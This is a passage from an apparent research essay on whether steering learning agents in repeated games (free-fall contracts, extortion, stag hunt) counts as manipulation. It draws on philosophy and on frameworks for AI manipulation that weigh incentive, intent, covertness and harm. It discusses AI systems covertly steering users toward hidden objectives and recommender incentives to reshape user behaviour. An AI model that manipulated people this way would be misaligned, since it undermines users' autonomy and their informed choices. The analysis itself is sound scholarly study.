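Of the five criteria, only disclosure directly concerns how the steering works. Philosophical accounts of manipulation also focus mostly on how the influence works. Some describe manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, others as tricking the person into a faulty belief, emotion or reason, and others as pressure that stops short of coercion.

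The free-fall contract and the three-action plan resemble trickery, because the steering player builds up a record that later misleads the learner. Extortion resembles pressure. The learner may fully understand its situation, but it loses 0.91 per round if it refuses to cooperate. The stag hunter uses neither trickery nor pressure. Once one player is committed to hunting stag, stag really is the better choice for the other.

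Whether the steering player profits from the learner's mistakes does not separate harm from help. It does distinguish the stag hunt from free fall. Both learners adapt slowly, but the stag hunter loses from the delay by coming home with nothing, while the principal in free fall profits from every round in which the agent keeps working unpaid. However, a driver who refuses to yield in chicken also loses when the learner adapts slowly, and still leaves the learner worse off.

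Some philosophers would not call the stag hunter's plan manipulation, since it changes the partner's situation and not how the partner sees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the two are hard to separate. Someone who threatens to end a friendship changes the other person's options, and Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, only leaves a handkerchief where it will arouse suspicion. Yet the threat seems to interfere with its target's mind at least as directly as the handkerchief does.

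*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes manipulation along four dimensions that cover both process and results: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if changing them helps it reach its objective. For example, a recommender system may get more engagement from users whose behaviour is easier to predict. Researchers can look for such incentives by diagramming how the system's outputs affect people and how people affect its reward.

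*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes the framework's definition of intent, which does not require a humanlike mind: a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. This distinguishes systematic manipulation from chance influence, and steering from two ordinary learners drifting into a bad outcome. But every steering player in the table has both the incentive and the intent to influence its partner, so these two dimensions cannot separate the stag hunter from the extortioner. The remaining dimensions, covertness and harm, give conflicting results for the free-fall contract and extortion.

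Intent is less clear when nobody planned the strategy. An algorithm that tests many page designs and keeps those that hold people's attention longest could end up with designs we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Shaper, the trained steering player, was developed in a similar way, through training that repeatedly altered it and favoured the versions that scored well. One response is to hold the designer responsible for not taking enough care, even if they never meant to manipulate anyone.

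Whether steering is covert also depends on what is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from the user, and studies whether an interface that discloses manipulation can reduce its effect on beliefs. The free-fall contract might not count under this definition, because the agent knows that the principal wants to make money. It would count under Strudler's definition, because the plan works only as long as the agent doesn't know when the pay will stop. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns against relying on it in every case. Nagging and peer pressure can be manipulative even though people usually notice them and often know exactly what the other person wants.

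Steering can also be manipulative and still benefit its target. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. She benefits, and the friend may have been right to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it would still have been better to help her without manipulation. So harm to the target cannot be the only thing that makes manipulation wrong.

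Some philosophers say that what remains is a failure to respect the target's autonomy or to treat the target as a person who can reason. A bidding algorithm has no autonomy to violate, so this objection would have to come from a person who relies on the algorithm. In the free-fall contract, that person could ask whether the principal could have achieved the same result openly. This is possible if the agent can pay a fixed fee. Suppose the agent pays the principal 6 per round and keeps everything the project earns. Heavy effort is then the agent's best choice, since it earns 20 at a cost of 12. The agent gets 2 per round, the same as in free fall, and the principal gets 6 instead of 5.5. An agent with no savings might be unable to pay the fee in advance, and then the principal may have no open plan that leaves both as well off as the hidden one.
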